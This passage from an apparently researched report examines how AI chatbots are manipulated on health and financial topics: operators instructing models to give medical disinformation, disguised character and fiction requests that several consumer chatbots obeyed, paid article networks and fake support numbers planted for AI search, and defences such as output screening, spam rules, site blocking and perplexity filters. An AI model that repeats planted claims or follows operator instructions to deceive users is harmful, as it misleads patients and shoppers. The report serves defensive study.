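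An honest operator can add the caution to the system instructions at almost no cost, but it may reduce accuracy, because a model that doubts unfamiliar terms could also doubt a genuine test for a rare disease. A hospital would need to try it on real but rare diseases and tests as well as invented ones. The caution doesn't protect against a malicious operator, who would leave it out.

The group's next study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, placed false claims in hospital discharge notes, social media posts and simulated cases. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports nine models and more than a million prompts, while HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* reports 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts. Models could repeat a fabricated recommendation from a discharge note as if it were standard care. Klang concluded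 that how a claim was written affected the models' responses more than whether it was correct. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that larger models tended to be less susceptible, with some exceptions.

### Newer chatbots and requests from users

Developers have replaced all five models from the operator experiment, and nobody appears to have published a direct repeat on 2026 models. In the nearest follow-up, *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (2026), Modi, Alex and colleagues sent 90 requests for health disinformation to each of six consumer chatbots over four days in November 2025. A third of the requests were direct, a third used a character as a disguise and a third used a fictional story. The person making such a request knows that the text is false, so the danger is to whoever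 reads it later.

| Chatbot (model) | Direct | Character | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

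The results for ChatGPT and Claude are encouraging, but they do not show that these models would resist a dishonest operator, because the researchers tested finished products, including any filters the companies had built around the models. Copilot and ChatGPT both used OpenAI models of the same generation, yet Copilot produced disinformation 60 times and ChatGPT never did. The small difference between the two models may explain some of this gap, but the surrounding product probably matters too. An operator who builds a new chatbot through a developer interface may not get the same filters.

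In a similar test in 2023, Claude 2 refused every request for health disinformation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model, gave false answers to eight of 20 questions when an operator gave the instructions. A model can apparently learn to refuse users without learning to refuse operators as reliably.

### Refusals and corrections

Modi sees the partial resistance in the operator experiment as proof that effective safeguards are technically possible. Claude avoided disinformation in 12 of 20 answers while remaining a commercially useful model, so a model can resist some harmful instructions and still follow ordinary ones. It is less certain whether developers can make this resistance reliable. Gemini rejected all 30 direct requests in the later test but complied with 58 of the 60 disguised ones. Training a model to recognise blunt wording will not stop an operator who describes the same task more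 politely.

A model could also correct the falsehood instead of refusing. In one case in *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), a prompt asked for an article with false claims about diabetes drugs, including that long-term use severely damages the liver. Five of 11 models wrote it, and the other six refused, hedged or wrote an accurate article instead. On a usefulness scale from 0 to 3, a bare refusal scored 1, while the best answers corrected the claims and scored 3. This is only one case, but a refusal from a dishonest health chatbot may leave a patient wondering about a medicine that the patient would learn from a correction not to stop taking. Correcting the claim also means openly overriding the operator, which developers will want to reserve for clear cases.

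### Screening the answers

Modi and colleagues call for robust screening of outputs, in which a separate system checks each answer before the user sees it. This check does not require knowing what the operator intended, because a claim such as "HIV is airborne" is false whatever the instructions were.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes one such filter, which Alber and colleagues built from biomedical knowledge graphs. These are databases of known relations between medical concepts, such as drugs and diseases. They tested the filter on models whose training data they had deliberately corrupted. It caught 91.9 percent of the harmful answers, and 81.3 percent of the answers it flagged were harmful.

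Those figures would look worse on an ordinary chatbot. If we assume, for illustration, that half of the answers in the test were harmful, the filter must have flagged about 21 percent of the harmless ones by mistake. If a typical health service gave 10 harmful answers in every 1,000, the filter would catch nine of them but also flag about 210 harmless ones, and no company would want to block a fifth of its good answers.

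The same filter could be much more useful for finding dishonest operators. On the same assumptions, it would flag about four of 20 answers from an honest chatbot and about 18 of 20 from one instructed to lie about everything. A company could use that difference to choose which chatbots its staff inspect, without blocking individual answers. An operator who lied about only one product would be harder to detect, and the filter would still have to distinguish an answer that makes a false claim from one that quotes the claim to debunk it.

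Screening works only where someone other than the operator controls the system. Anyone can download the weights of a model such as Llama and run it on a private server, where no company checks the answers. The operator can also train the model further to weaken its refusals.

### Checking published chatbots

The owner of a public chatbot store can check chatbots before people use them. *GPT in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) warned early on that attackers could easily make malicious GPTs, but found that simple checks were very effective at detecting them. It also proposed involving the community, as Android's app store does.

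User ratings do not seem to help much in identifying accurate medical chatbots. Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (*Do No Harm?*, 2026) collected data on 6,233 medical GPTs in OpenAI's store in January 2026 and found that 91 percent had no ratings. They asked 1,500 of the GPTs a diagnostic question five times each and scored the answers for accuracy. Among the 1,000 most used, accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of conversations or with good or bad reviews. This is not surprising, since patients often cannot tell a wrong diagnosis from a right one.

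The team also had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions with OpenAI's usage policies. It flagged 49.8 percent of the sample for misuse, including 54.3 percent of the 1,000 most used. The policy categories covered health consultations, scams, privacy violations and illicit activities, so a GPT could be in breach without giving false information, for example by offering an accurate diagnosis. The average accuracy score was 0.92 out of 1, which suggests that few of the GPTs had instructions to answer everything falsely. Five scored zero, but only because they refused to give medical advice.

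A malicious operator can write a harmless description, so a store also needs to test its chatbots' answers. It could ask every medical GPT the ten questions from the operator experiment before publication, and again at random intervals in case the operator changes the instructions. OpenAI limited outside researchers to about 100 prompts every three hours, but it need not apply that limit to its own checks. Omar and colleagues similarly suggest using invented medical terms to test systems before hospitals adopt them. Neither check would cover a chatbot that someone builds through a developer interface and puts on a private website. The company that runs the model may then be the only party besides the operator that can see both the instructions and the answers.

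## Who is already manipulating AI answers about health and money?

In China, businesses can pay a vendor to get them into AI answers. The vendor writes promotional articles and publishes them through accounts it controls, on sites that chatbots search. *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mapped one such operation and checked whether nine AI assistants cited its articles. Germain's examples of gummies, clinics and gold companies were individual cases, whereas this study measured both the supply of articles and their appearance in answers.

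### Two articles for a company that does not exist

The articles look like ordinary ones, and nothing on the accounts shows that they work together. So the researchers started by paying a vendor to publish two articles about a fictitious company. The articles appeared on the video site Bilibili and the news platform 360kuai. They are the only ones in the study that the team knows were paid for.

From there the team followed brand names. A paid article has to name its client, and unconnected writers rarely post about the same obscure brand on the same day. The researchers collected the titles an account had published, had a language model pick out likely clients, searched the platforms for those names and examined the accounts that turned up. They counted an account as part of the network if it had been active since the start of 2025 and showed at least one of three signs:

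- it promoted several clients;
- it shared titles about a client with another account;
- it posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

Each accepted account supplied more brand names to search for, and the team stopped when new searches turned up few new accounts.

Including those on Baijiahao, Baidu's publishing platform, the search found 3,755 accounts on three platforms. The team collected articles from 2,016 of them, excluded 31 genuine news outlets and studied the other 1,985. It classified 466,357 of their roughly 733,000 articles as paid promotion, mostly based on the wording of the titles.

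Both counts are uncertain. A person who checked 153 of the articles agreed with the classification 89 percent of the time. In a check of 72 accounts, the rule accepted 65, of which 60 (92 percent) belonged to the network. But accepting all 72 would have been right 90 percent of the time, because only seven were ordinary accounts, and the rule accepted five of those. Some of the 1,985 accounts may therefore have nothing to do with the network. The team also missed accounts, and estimates that it found about two thirds of the Bilibili accounts that a search by client name could reach.

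The timing is better evidence of an organised operation than the label on any one article. For the median client on Bilibili, in 61.5 percent of the weeks when one account promoted the client, another account did too, compared with 29.4 percent if the timing had been random. The result held when the researchers removed accounts they had included only because of same-day posting. One anti-wrinkle "top ten" list appeared 751 times across 215 accounts, with small changes to the title.

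### Liver pills, loans and ranked lists

Consumer goods such as bicycles and cat food made up 36 percent of placements for the smaller brands that the team identified, health products 17 percent, financial services 14 percent, and beauty and education 13 percent each. The health clients include a maker of liver pills and a traditional medicine clinic, and the financial clients include lenders and a stock-advice firm. These percentages may not hold for all 466,357 articles, because only 11 percent of them name an identified client in the title.

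The usual format is a ranked list with the client at the top, like Germain's list of hot-dog eaters. On the network's main Bilibili accounts, these lists grew from 16 percent of placements in 2024 to 57 percent in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search. The growth came mostly from accounts that began publishing in 2025, and 79 percent of their placements were lists. Older accounts hardly changed what they wrote.

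A ranked list probably works better on a chatbot than a press release does. Its title is worded like a shopper's question, so it closely matches the search query, and the ranking gives the model an answer to copy. Tang and colleagues found that the Baijiahao accounts cited by assistants published more lists than the accounts that no assistant cited, but they did not test the two formats by publishing the same claim in both. On Bilibili, the median account in the network has nine followers, so human readers can't have been the main audience there.

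One of these accounts has a name like a news outlet's. It has three followers and has posted 915 promotional articles for 44 clients. An assistant called Metaso cited it in reply to a question about private hospitals. Assistants also cited a page that ranked a brand of quercetin, a plant compound sold as a supplement, first for its "lung-clearing effect" and claimed it was 87 percent ahead. Another page they cited advised people with fatty liver to choose a brand with clear clinical data and to keep taking it, and gave the client's brand as its example.

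### What nine assistants cited

In October 2026 the team asked nine assistants ten shopping questions, usually three times each. Nine of the questions asked for recommendations in a client's line of business, such as liver pills or stock advice. The team could open 1,580 of the different pages the assistants cited. Accounts in the network had written 4.5 percent of these pages. Including copies on other sites raised the share to 7.2 percent, and including every page that named the client raised it to 20 percent. The last figure is an upper limit because it includes honest reviews and news.

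A second test covered 14 other clients with long campaigns. For each client, the team asked a question about the product category and recorded whether the answer named the client and whether it named a leading brand outside the network.

| Assistant | Cited pages by network accounts | Cited pages, widest count | Answers naming client | Answers naming leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
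| Metaso | 5% | 25% | – | – |
| Gemini | 2% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

Wenxin accounts for roughly four fifths of the citations in the first column, and without it the share would be about 1 percent. Baijiahao supplied 27 percent of Wenxin's citations, consistent with the preference for Baidu's own sites that the Fudan researchers found. The other assistants mostly cited copies of the network's articles on other websites. The ChatGPT and Gemini figures come from developer versions running GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are much older than the models in today's apps.

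Overall, the eight assistants in the second test named the clients in 52 percent of cases and the leading brands in 68 percent. Neither figure shows how much the articles helped, because nobody knows how often the assistants would have named the clients without them. A company that can pay for months of articles may also have real customers and real reviews, which could lead assistants to name it anyway. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare answers before and after a campaign, or choose at random which of several similar brands to promote.

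Assistants did not name clients with more articles more often, either in this test or in a separate one with 40 clients. The product category mattered far more. Assistants named the client in at least 79 percent of answers in five categories, including exam preparation, and in at most 17 percent in four, including cat food. The articles may still have an effect, since single pages were enough to influence answers in the experiments by Germain and by Guerra and colleagues. It may be that only the first few articles help.

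The clearest trace of the network in AI answers involves a client that sells bicycles. The network's articles rank bicycle brands as "one king and four queens", with the client as king. Wenxin repeated this ranking in two of three answers about road bikes. Google's AI Overviews named a rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. Even in this case, the team could not tell which page Wenxin had taken the phrase from, because a car website outside the mapped network contained a long passage of the same text.

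Assistants did better when someone asked about a company by name. Regulators had penalized one client, a stock-advice firm, and 19 of 25 answers about its reliability mentioned the penalty, even though the network had published articles defending the firm. But someone who asks only for a good stock adviser may not think to ask whether a particular firm is reliable.

### A wristband on national television

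China's state broadcaster demonstrated how such a service works on 15 March 2026, in its annual consumer rights programme. The product was an invented wristband called the Apollo-9, with "quantum-entanglement sensors" and a monitor that measured blood glucose without piercing the skin, according to *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026). China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) reports that an industry insider ran the demonstration with software that anyone could buy on a Chinese shopping site. The software produced articles with made-up reviews and experts.

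Cheng reports that two AI models recommended the wristband within hours. China Media Project describes one chatbot doing so within hours and several platforms three days later. According to TechRepublic's *China Probe*, the programme did not name the two chatbots, and the question was about smart health bracelets in general. Many real bracelets exist, so this was not a data void like the Ulvexa case. By contrast, most services had ignored the Fudan team's invented product. The difference might be due to the number of articles or to the sites the chatbots search, but the television demonstration cannot show which because it provides no count of failed attempts.

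ByteDance said its chatbot Doubao was unaffected. Alibaba said the core reasoning ability of its Qwen model was unaffected. That hardly answers the complaint, because a model can reason well from a false page and still give a false answer. The Apollo-9 was never on sale, but a person with diabetes who believed the claims about such a monitor could be in danger.

The broadcast had used ranked lists as evidence, and the network that Tang and colleagues were following moved away from them. Titles announcing a ranking fell from 50 percent of placements on the network's main Bilibili accounts in December 2025 to 18 percent in September 2026, while titles posing a buyer's question became more common. The number of accounts publishing each month did not fall.

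The bicycle client's articles kept the ranking format until the first days of September, when 71 of the 80 new ones took other forms. Many were presented as corrections to misleading rankings or AI answers, then gave the client's "real" position. The change coincided with a regulator's bulletin condemning malicious marketing through GEO. It may have been an attempt at evasion, or the client may have ordered something different.

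GEO vendors also sell influence over the chatbot answers investors read, according to Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026). An executive in the business says listed companies, their publicity firms and GEO vendors meet before earnings announcements. The vendor checks how chatbots currently answer likely questions, then publishes material supporting the version the company prefers. The price is around 50,000 yuan (roughly $7,000) a quarter. Some clients want to bury bad news, and others want to spread damaging information about a competitor.

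The vendors guarantee that 80 to 90 percent of investors who ask a chatbot about the company's earnings will see the tailored version. This is hard to believe in general, because sellers have reason to exaggerate and the network's clients have had uneven results. It is more plausible for a small company whose earnings no journalist covers. The vendors are explicit that they intend to influence AI. It is less certain that individual clients of the network intend this, because a brand may pay an agency for publicity without knowing how the agency provides it.

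### Peptides on a biohacking forum

Reddit's r/biohackers is a long-running forum about supplements and experimental ways to improve the body. In June 2026 its moderators accused companies that sell peptides and hormone replacement therapy of covertly promoting them there so that chatbots would pick up the posts. "Companies are using us for AEO", they wrote, meaning answer engine optimisation, another name for GEO. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that the moderators banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are short chains of amino acids. Some are approved medicines, but companies also market them for unapproved uses or sell them on a grey market.

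An incident entry by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also mentions marketing firms that use AI agents to post the material. The entry, *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs*, summarises press coverage and is not a separate investigation.

Moderators are in a good position to recognise a campaign, since they see the accounts and the posts they remove. The motive is harder to establish, because a peptide seller would have reason to post to the many possible customers on a popular forum even if no chatbot ever used the posts. The moderators also did not measure whether any chatbot's answers changed. The best indication that such posts could change answers is the fake-supplement simulation by Zhang and colleagues.

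### Numbers that reach the wrong call centre

In September 2026 three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, described a campaign, known as Dark Sourcery, that puts false company telephone numbers into chatbots' answers. Someone who asks for an airline's number to change a flight, for example, may get a false one. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that the researchers had detected attacks on 374 brands, including Lufthansa, Delta, Airbnb and Chase. The scammers publish thousands of posts a day on social media and on university and government websites, and disguise the numbers so that filters miss them but AI systems can still read them.

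A caller reaches a professional-sounding call centre that offers to help with a real task but charges far more than the airline or bank would. Some victims may get the service they wanted and never notice the scam. Scammers targeted 374 brands, but that figure does not measure how often a chatbot gave out a false phone number.

Globes reports that the campaign uses GEO techniques, which is good evidence that the scammers are targeting AI answers. They may also be targeting ordinary search results. Gizmodo notes that con artists have planted fake support numbers in Google Search for years, and describes an earlier report by the security company Aurascape on the same trick in Perplexity and Google AI Overviews.

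Google told the three researchers that misleading AI answers fell outside its reward programme for security flaws. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible" because a model's responses vary from one query to the next. But a false number that appears in one answer out of twenty will still reach many people if enough of them ask. Removing the posts may not end the problem quickly, because archived copies remain available. In an earlier case involving cruise lines, OpenAI said its systems can take time to reflect a page's removal, according to TechSpot's *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers*.

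### Risky shops without a known manipulator

Chatbots also send people to risky websites that may not have been designed to manipulate chatbots. Podqi, a company that sells brand protection, tested Perplexity, ChatGPT and Gemini in September 2026 with questions about where to buy 151 brands. Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that risky sites appeared in about 9 percent of the 6,795 answers: 15 percent of Perplexity's, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's.

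Podqi counted any appearance of a risky site, even when the chatbot warned against it. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that, of the answers that showed a risky site, 57 percent recommended it as a place to shop, 34 percent listed it without comment and 9 percent warned against it. About 5 percent of all answers therefore recommended a risky shop. ChatGPT gave warnings most often, in 24 percent of its answers that showed a risky site.

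The test does not show that anyone set out to influence the chatbots. "Risky" covered shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned web addresses. An abandoned address is harmless until a scammer buys it, and then an old recommendation may lead to a working fake shop. Some errors did not come from a planted page. When asked for a brand's regional websites, the chatbots sometimes made up a site for a brand that had none. In another case, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and vouched for its goods.

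Risky links were about twice as common for smaller brands as for well-known ones, which fits the data-void explanation. The overall rate fell from 12 to 7 percent between the two rounds of the test. The products may have improved, but two rounds within one month are too few to establish a trend. Podqi also has a commercial interest in making the problem look serious.

### Known losses

The most detailed account of a victim concerns Alex Rivlin, a Las Vegas property developer who asked Google's AI for a number to book a shuttle to his Royal Caribbean cruise. The person who answered knew the pick-up point and quoted accurate prices, so Rivlin gave his card details. Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* reports that he found fraudulent charges the next morning. Particle News' *Google’s AI Search Surfaced Scam Support Numbers, Prompting Company Action* says he only "nearly" lost money, so he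 may have got the money back.

Particle News also reports that a customer of Swiggy, an Indian delivery company, lost more than $3,400 after calling a number that Google displayed. Swiggy offers support only by chat, so any phone number that a search found for it was bound to be false.

Fake shops can cause similar losses. In June 2026 the scam-checking service Ask Silver found links in ChatGPT's shopping results to clones of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. TechSpot explains that the clones take orders, deliver nothing and steal the buyers' payment details. That account doesn't show how many customers arrived through ChatGPT. Podqi's test doesn't either, because it used prepared questions and followed no real shoppers.

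No comparable case involving someone's health appears to be on record. Tang and colleagues found assistants citing pages that tell patients which liver pills to take, but did not follow anyone who bought the pills. The moderators of r/biohackers described the sellers but not their customers. No one has counted the investors who acted on a tailored account of a company's earnings, either.

The lack of reported cases is partly to be expected. Someone who has paid a fake call centre has a card statement and a record of the call, and probably remembers where the number came from. Someone who takes a useless pill may notice nothing, or may blame the illness when it gets worse. By then they have forgotten the chatbot's answer, and a doctor has little reason to ask about it. The lack of reports is therefore poor evidence that few people have been harmed.

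## Can planted content be kept away from the model?

In the simulated attack on Reddit threads, the agent named the fictitious restaurant or coin in its reports only if it had received the altered text. Keeping planted text out of the model's context would therefore stop this kind of manipulation completely, and several parties can try to do so. A search engine can demote a page, a forum can delete a comment, a regulator can punish whoever paid for an article, and a chatbot's developer can filter search results before the model reads them.

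### Google's spam rules

On 15 May 2026 Google changed the opening lines of its spam policies, which now count "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as spam. PPC Land (2026) reports that the change introduced no new rules and that Google wanted to clarify that the existing ones cover all of Search, including AI Overviews and the conversational AI Mode. Ticong (2026) reports in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* that Google says it was already enforcing these rules. If so, they were in force in February, when AI Overviews repeated Germain's hot dog ranking within a day.

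Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers, who can impose a penalty called a manual action. An offending site may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google builds its AI answers on the same ranking systems, so a site that disappears from the results should disappear from those answers too.

The new definition covers almost any planted page, but the specific rules are narrower. The rule against "scaled content abuse" forbids producing many pages mainly to influence rankings, which fits the mass-produced lists of liver pills and face creams. The site reputation policy forbids placing a page on a respected site mainly to benefit from that site's standing. One of Google's examples is an educational site that hosts sponsored reviews of payday loans. But Google exempts press release services, forums and comment sections, so this policy does not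 cover the paid press releases behind the ranking of Turkish hair clinics, or a Reddit comment that recommends a product.

Germain's page meets the general definition because he wrote it to change what chatbots said. It would still have been hard to catch, because it was one original page on his own site, with no hidden text or bought links, and the chatbots were repeating it before any reviewer was likely to have seen it. A penalty would not have harmed him much either, since the site gets little traffic. A software company that depends on search for customers has far more to lose from a penalty than someone who can register another web address for a few dollars.

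Google has also needed years to enforce earlier rules of this kind. It announced the site reputation rule in March 2024 and began manual enforcement that May, but PPC Land reports that automated detection was still developing in 2025. Google made its first large algorithmic change against paid links in 2012, but did not fully use its current detection system, SpamBrain, against them until December 2022. PPC Land expects enforcement against invented brand mentions to follow a similar course.

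Google released a spam update on 24 June and completed it two days later. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out* (2026) quotes Google calling it "a normal spam update" for all languages and locations. Another ran from 18 to 21 August, according to Google's status page, *August 2026 spam update* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* notes that Google has not explained how it will enforce the rule on AI answers.

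Nobody appears to have measured what either update did to those answers. In October, after both updates, Tang and colleagues still found Google's AI answers citing articles from the Chinese promotion network. These articles, including copies on other sites, made up 3 percent of the pages cited by AI Overviews and 5 percent of those cited by AI Mode. There is no count from before the updates to compare these figures with.

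### Are self-promoting lists losing their effect?

The best evidence that Google has changed something is that sites with many lists in which a company ranks itself first began to lose visibility in ordinary search results around 20 January 2026. Search Engine Land reports Ray's finding that several lost 30 to 50 percent of their visibility within weeks, mostly in the sections that held the lists. Google had not confirmed any change. Most of the affected companies had also been mass-producing other kinds of pages, so the lists may not have been the only cause.

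Ray, in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, then collected Google's AI Overviews for 100 questions of the form "best help desk software" on 15 April, 15 May and 8 June 2026. Eighty of the questions produced an overview. The overviews cited companies' own lists 323 times, but in 224 of those cases (69 percent) they did not recommend the company that wrote the list. For example, the firm Pylon ranked itself first for help desk software. Google cited Pylon's list but recommended Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout, which Pylon had named as competitors.

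Ray concludes that Google has separated what it cites from what it recommends, and that recommendations now depend on how widely other sites discuss and link to a brand. This would be a sensible defence, because a company can write any number of pages about itself but has less control over what others write. However, she has no figures from before April, so she can't rule out that AI Overviews always preferred well-known brands, and most of the omitted companies were small. The June spam update can't explain the result, because she last collected data two weeks before it.

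An earlier study found no sign of filtering. *Self-promotional listicles analysis* (Wells, 2026) tracked 232,000 citations in answers about software from six AI search products between December 2025 and February 2026. Self-promoting lists received about one in ten of these citations throughout. The study comes from Peec AI, which sells software for tracking brands in AI answers, and Ray is a consultant in the same business. Both results can be true, because Wells counted citations over the winter and Ray counted recommendations in the spring. Google could have changed who gets recommended without changing which pages it cites.

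Such lists made up 3.6 percent of ChatGPT's citations, compared with 10.3 percent for Google's AI Mode and 10.4 percent for Perplexity. ChatGPT's lower figure would be consistent with a filter, and OpenAI told Germain in February that it was working on the problem. But Wells also found that ChatGPT used more educational and training sites, and a general preference for those sites could explain the figure without any measure against manipulation.

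Even if Ray is right, this kind of defence works only in markets with many competitors. When Google disregards what Pylon says about itself, it can recommend three better-known companies instead. For Ulvexa, or for the best hot dog eater among technology journalists, there is no established leader, and a filter would have to disregard the only page on the subject.

### Regulators in China and Europe

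China has gone furthest. Its Advertising Law requires advertising to be identifiable as advertising, and guidance from 2024 applies this to online articles that promote a product without a label. Tang and colleagues explain that such an article counts as covert advertising under this standard even if everything in it is accurate. The regulator only has to establish that the article is an advertisement, not whether a liver pill works. That can still be difficult, since even Tang and colleagues could be certain only about the two articles they had bought themselves.

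On 30 April 2026, after the television programme about the Apollo-9 wristband, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced a campaign against the misuse of AI. MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) reports that the campaign was to last four months and, unlike the previous year's, covered data poisoning. GMT8 Press's English text of the notice lists three forms of data poisoning: tampering with training data, forging authoritative data, and malicious marketing through GEO. A bulletin on 2 September again named GEO marketing.

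The OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that the crackdown removed or penalised more than 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps. These totals also include violent material, impersonation and content that endangers children, and they do not show how much was GEO marketing. The network that Tang and colleagues followed kept publishing, and they note that official action has targeted individual vendors and articles. Over time, 188 accounts had published articles for the bicycle client alone, so losing a few would have made little difference.

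Action by the European Commission has weakened one of Google's spam rules. In November 2025, the Commission opened an investigation into the site reputation policy under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. News sites earn money by hosting shopping guides and discount codes from other companies, and Google had been demoting some of these pages. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) reports the Commission's concern that the policy affected "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites".

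Reuters reported Google's response on 28 August 2026 in *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*. Since 30 August, penalties under this rule have not affected the results shown to users in the European Economic Area. Google may instead treat the offending section as separate from the rest of the site, so that over time the section ranks on its own merits (Google, *Update to the Site Reputation Policy*, 2026).

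In Europe, a scammer who places a page on a respected site may therefore still lose the benefit of that site's reputation, but perhaps more slowly, and the page can stay in the results. Google's other spam rules still apply there. The Commission was concerned with fairness to publishers, not planted content, but its case shows a problem with any such rule. A paid page on a newspaper's website may be meant to mislead a chatbot, or it may help pay the newspaper's reporters, and a search engine that also sells advertising is not a neutral judge of the difference.

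### Forum moderators

Moderators can remove a planted comment before a search engine indexes it. The moderators of r/biohackers went further and banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The ban deprives sellers of a place to advertise, but it also stops members from posting honest questions. It doesn't remove planted comments from old threads either, and the attack that Zhang and colleagues simulated adds a comment to an existing thread that search engines already favour.

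How well moderation works depends on the community. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of Reddit by Corsi and colleagues, which found that members of highly institutionalised communities moderated much more, while other communities consistently voted up material from unreliable sources. Even many careful volunteers can miss a hoax. One editor of the Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of false articles about Russian history, which went unnoticed for more than ten years until 2022. A planted recommendation may be even harder to spot, because it can be a single sentence.

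Google has added context labels to some of the Reddit material in its AI Overviews, according to Search Engine Journal. A label may make readers more careful, but it doesn't keep a planted comment from reaching the model. Forum moderators could not have stopped the hot dog page, because Germain owned the site.

### Blocking sites that the public can edit

A chatbot's developer can filter search results without waiting for Google or Reddit to act. The simplest filter discards every result from sites where the public can post. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM, one of their three open-source research agents. They blocked Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora, and ran all 176 questions with and without the block. A language model then graded each report from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth.

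| Average per question | No blocking | Eight sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Length of the report in words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality grade (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources (higher is more varied) | 0.604 | 0.585 |

A comment on a blocked site cannot reach the model, and blocking lowered the reports' grade by only 0.04. Zhang and colleagues still write in their abstract that blocking "degrades the quality of generated reports", and Search Engine Journal repeats this conclusion. They argue that the grade is a poor measure of what is lost, because it mostly reflects how well the underlying model writes. A report on Mexican food near Austin can be fluent and well organised without the opinions of anyone who has eaten there. The diversity score is also limited, because it does not fully capture the difference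 between a first-person anecdote and an official page.

This objection is reasonable, but it means nobody knows how much worse blocking makes the reports. To find out, researchers would need to have people who know the subject compare the two sets of reports, or check whether the recommended restaurants are any good. The effect probably varies with the question. Someone who wants to cancel a Comcast contract may learn more from other customers than from Comcast, while a parent asking about a child's medicine loses little without Reddit. The researchers also tested only Co-STORM, which did not run extra searches to replace the missing pages. OmniThink retrieves fewer than half as many pages, so blocking might affect it more.

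A developer has to name the sites to block, and there are too many public forums and wikis to name them all. The list would not have included Germain's personal website or any of the sites that Guerra and colleagues set up for their invented claims. Blocking can also help an attacker who owns a site. If a Reddit thread is the only place where anyone has questioned an obscure peptide, blocking Reddit leaves nothing to contradict the seller's pages.

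### Screening each piece of text

A more selective filter examines each snippet and discards only the suspicious ones. A language model could do this with one extra call per snippet. Zhang and colleagues calculated that, for their three agents, checking only the snippets from public forums and similar sites would add 1.4 to 5.3 calls per question, an increase of 7 to 11 percent. Checking every snippet would add 5.9 to 28.4 calls, or 33 to 61 percent.

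These figures probably overstate the expense. A call that reads a 25-word snippet uses much less computation than one that writes a report, and a small model might be good enough. The delay for users may be a bigger problem than the expense for developers.

The study doesn't answer the more important question of whether such a screen would work. Search Engine Journal lists screening with a language model among the defences the team tried, but the team calculated only what it would cost, not how many planted snippets it would catch. The team also gives reasons to doubt the cheaper option of training a small classifier. No collection of labelled examples exists to train it on, manipulators would change their wording as it improved, and every mistake would remove an honest post that happened to name a product.

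A model that sees only the snippet has very little evidence of whether it was planted, because an honest diner and a restaurant's marketing agent can write exactly the same sentence about the same restaurant. A screen should do better with claims that contradict established knowledge, such as the claim that a supplement cures diabetes. It might also have stopped the hot dog page, because a competitive eating league for technology reporters is odd enough to make a careful reader suspicious, but ChatGPT and Gemini read the same page and repeated its claims.

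### Why a test for unnatural text fails

Zhang and colleagues did test one family of filters, which look for text that a language model finds hard to predict. The standard measure is perplexity. The filter passes a text through a language model, which assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and then averages the results:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(wordᵢ | earlier words) )

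Here N is the number of words (strictly, of the fragments the model works with). If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20, and if the probability is 1 in 5,000, as it might be for a meaningless string, the perplexity is 5,000.

Such a filter can work against some older attacks on retrieval. In those attacks, a program tries combinations of characters until it finds a string that the retriever scores as very similar to the expected question. The string usually makes no sense to a person, and its perplexity is far above that of normal writing, so a filter that discards everything over a certain threshold can remove it.

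The planted recommendations in this study, by contrast, came from GPT-4o-mini, and language models tend to choose likely words. The real posts around them come from people who use slang, leave out words and change the subject mid-sentence, so those posts are less predictable to another language model.

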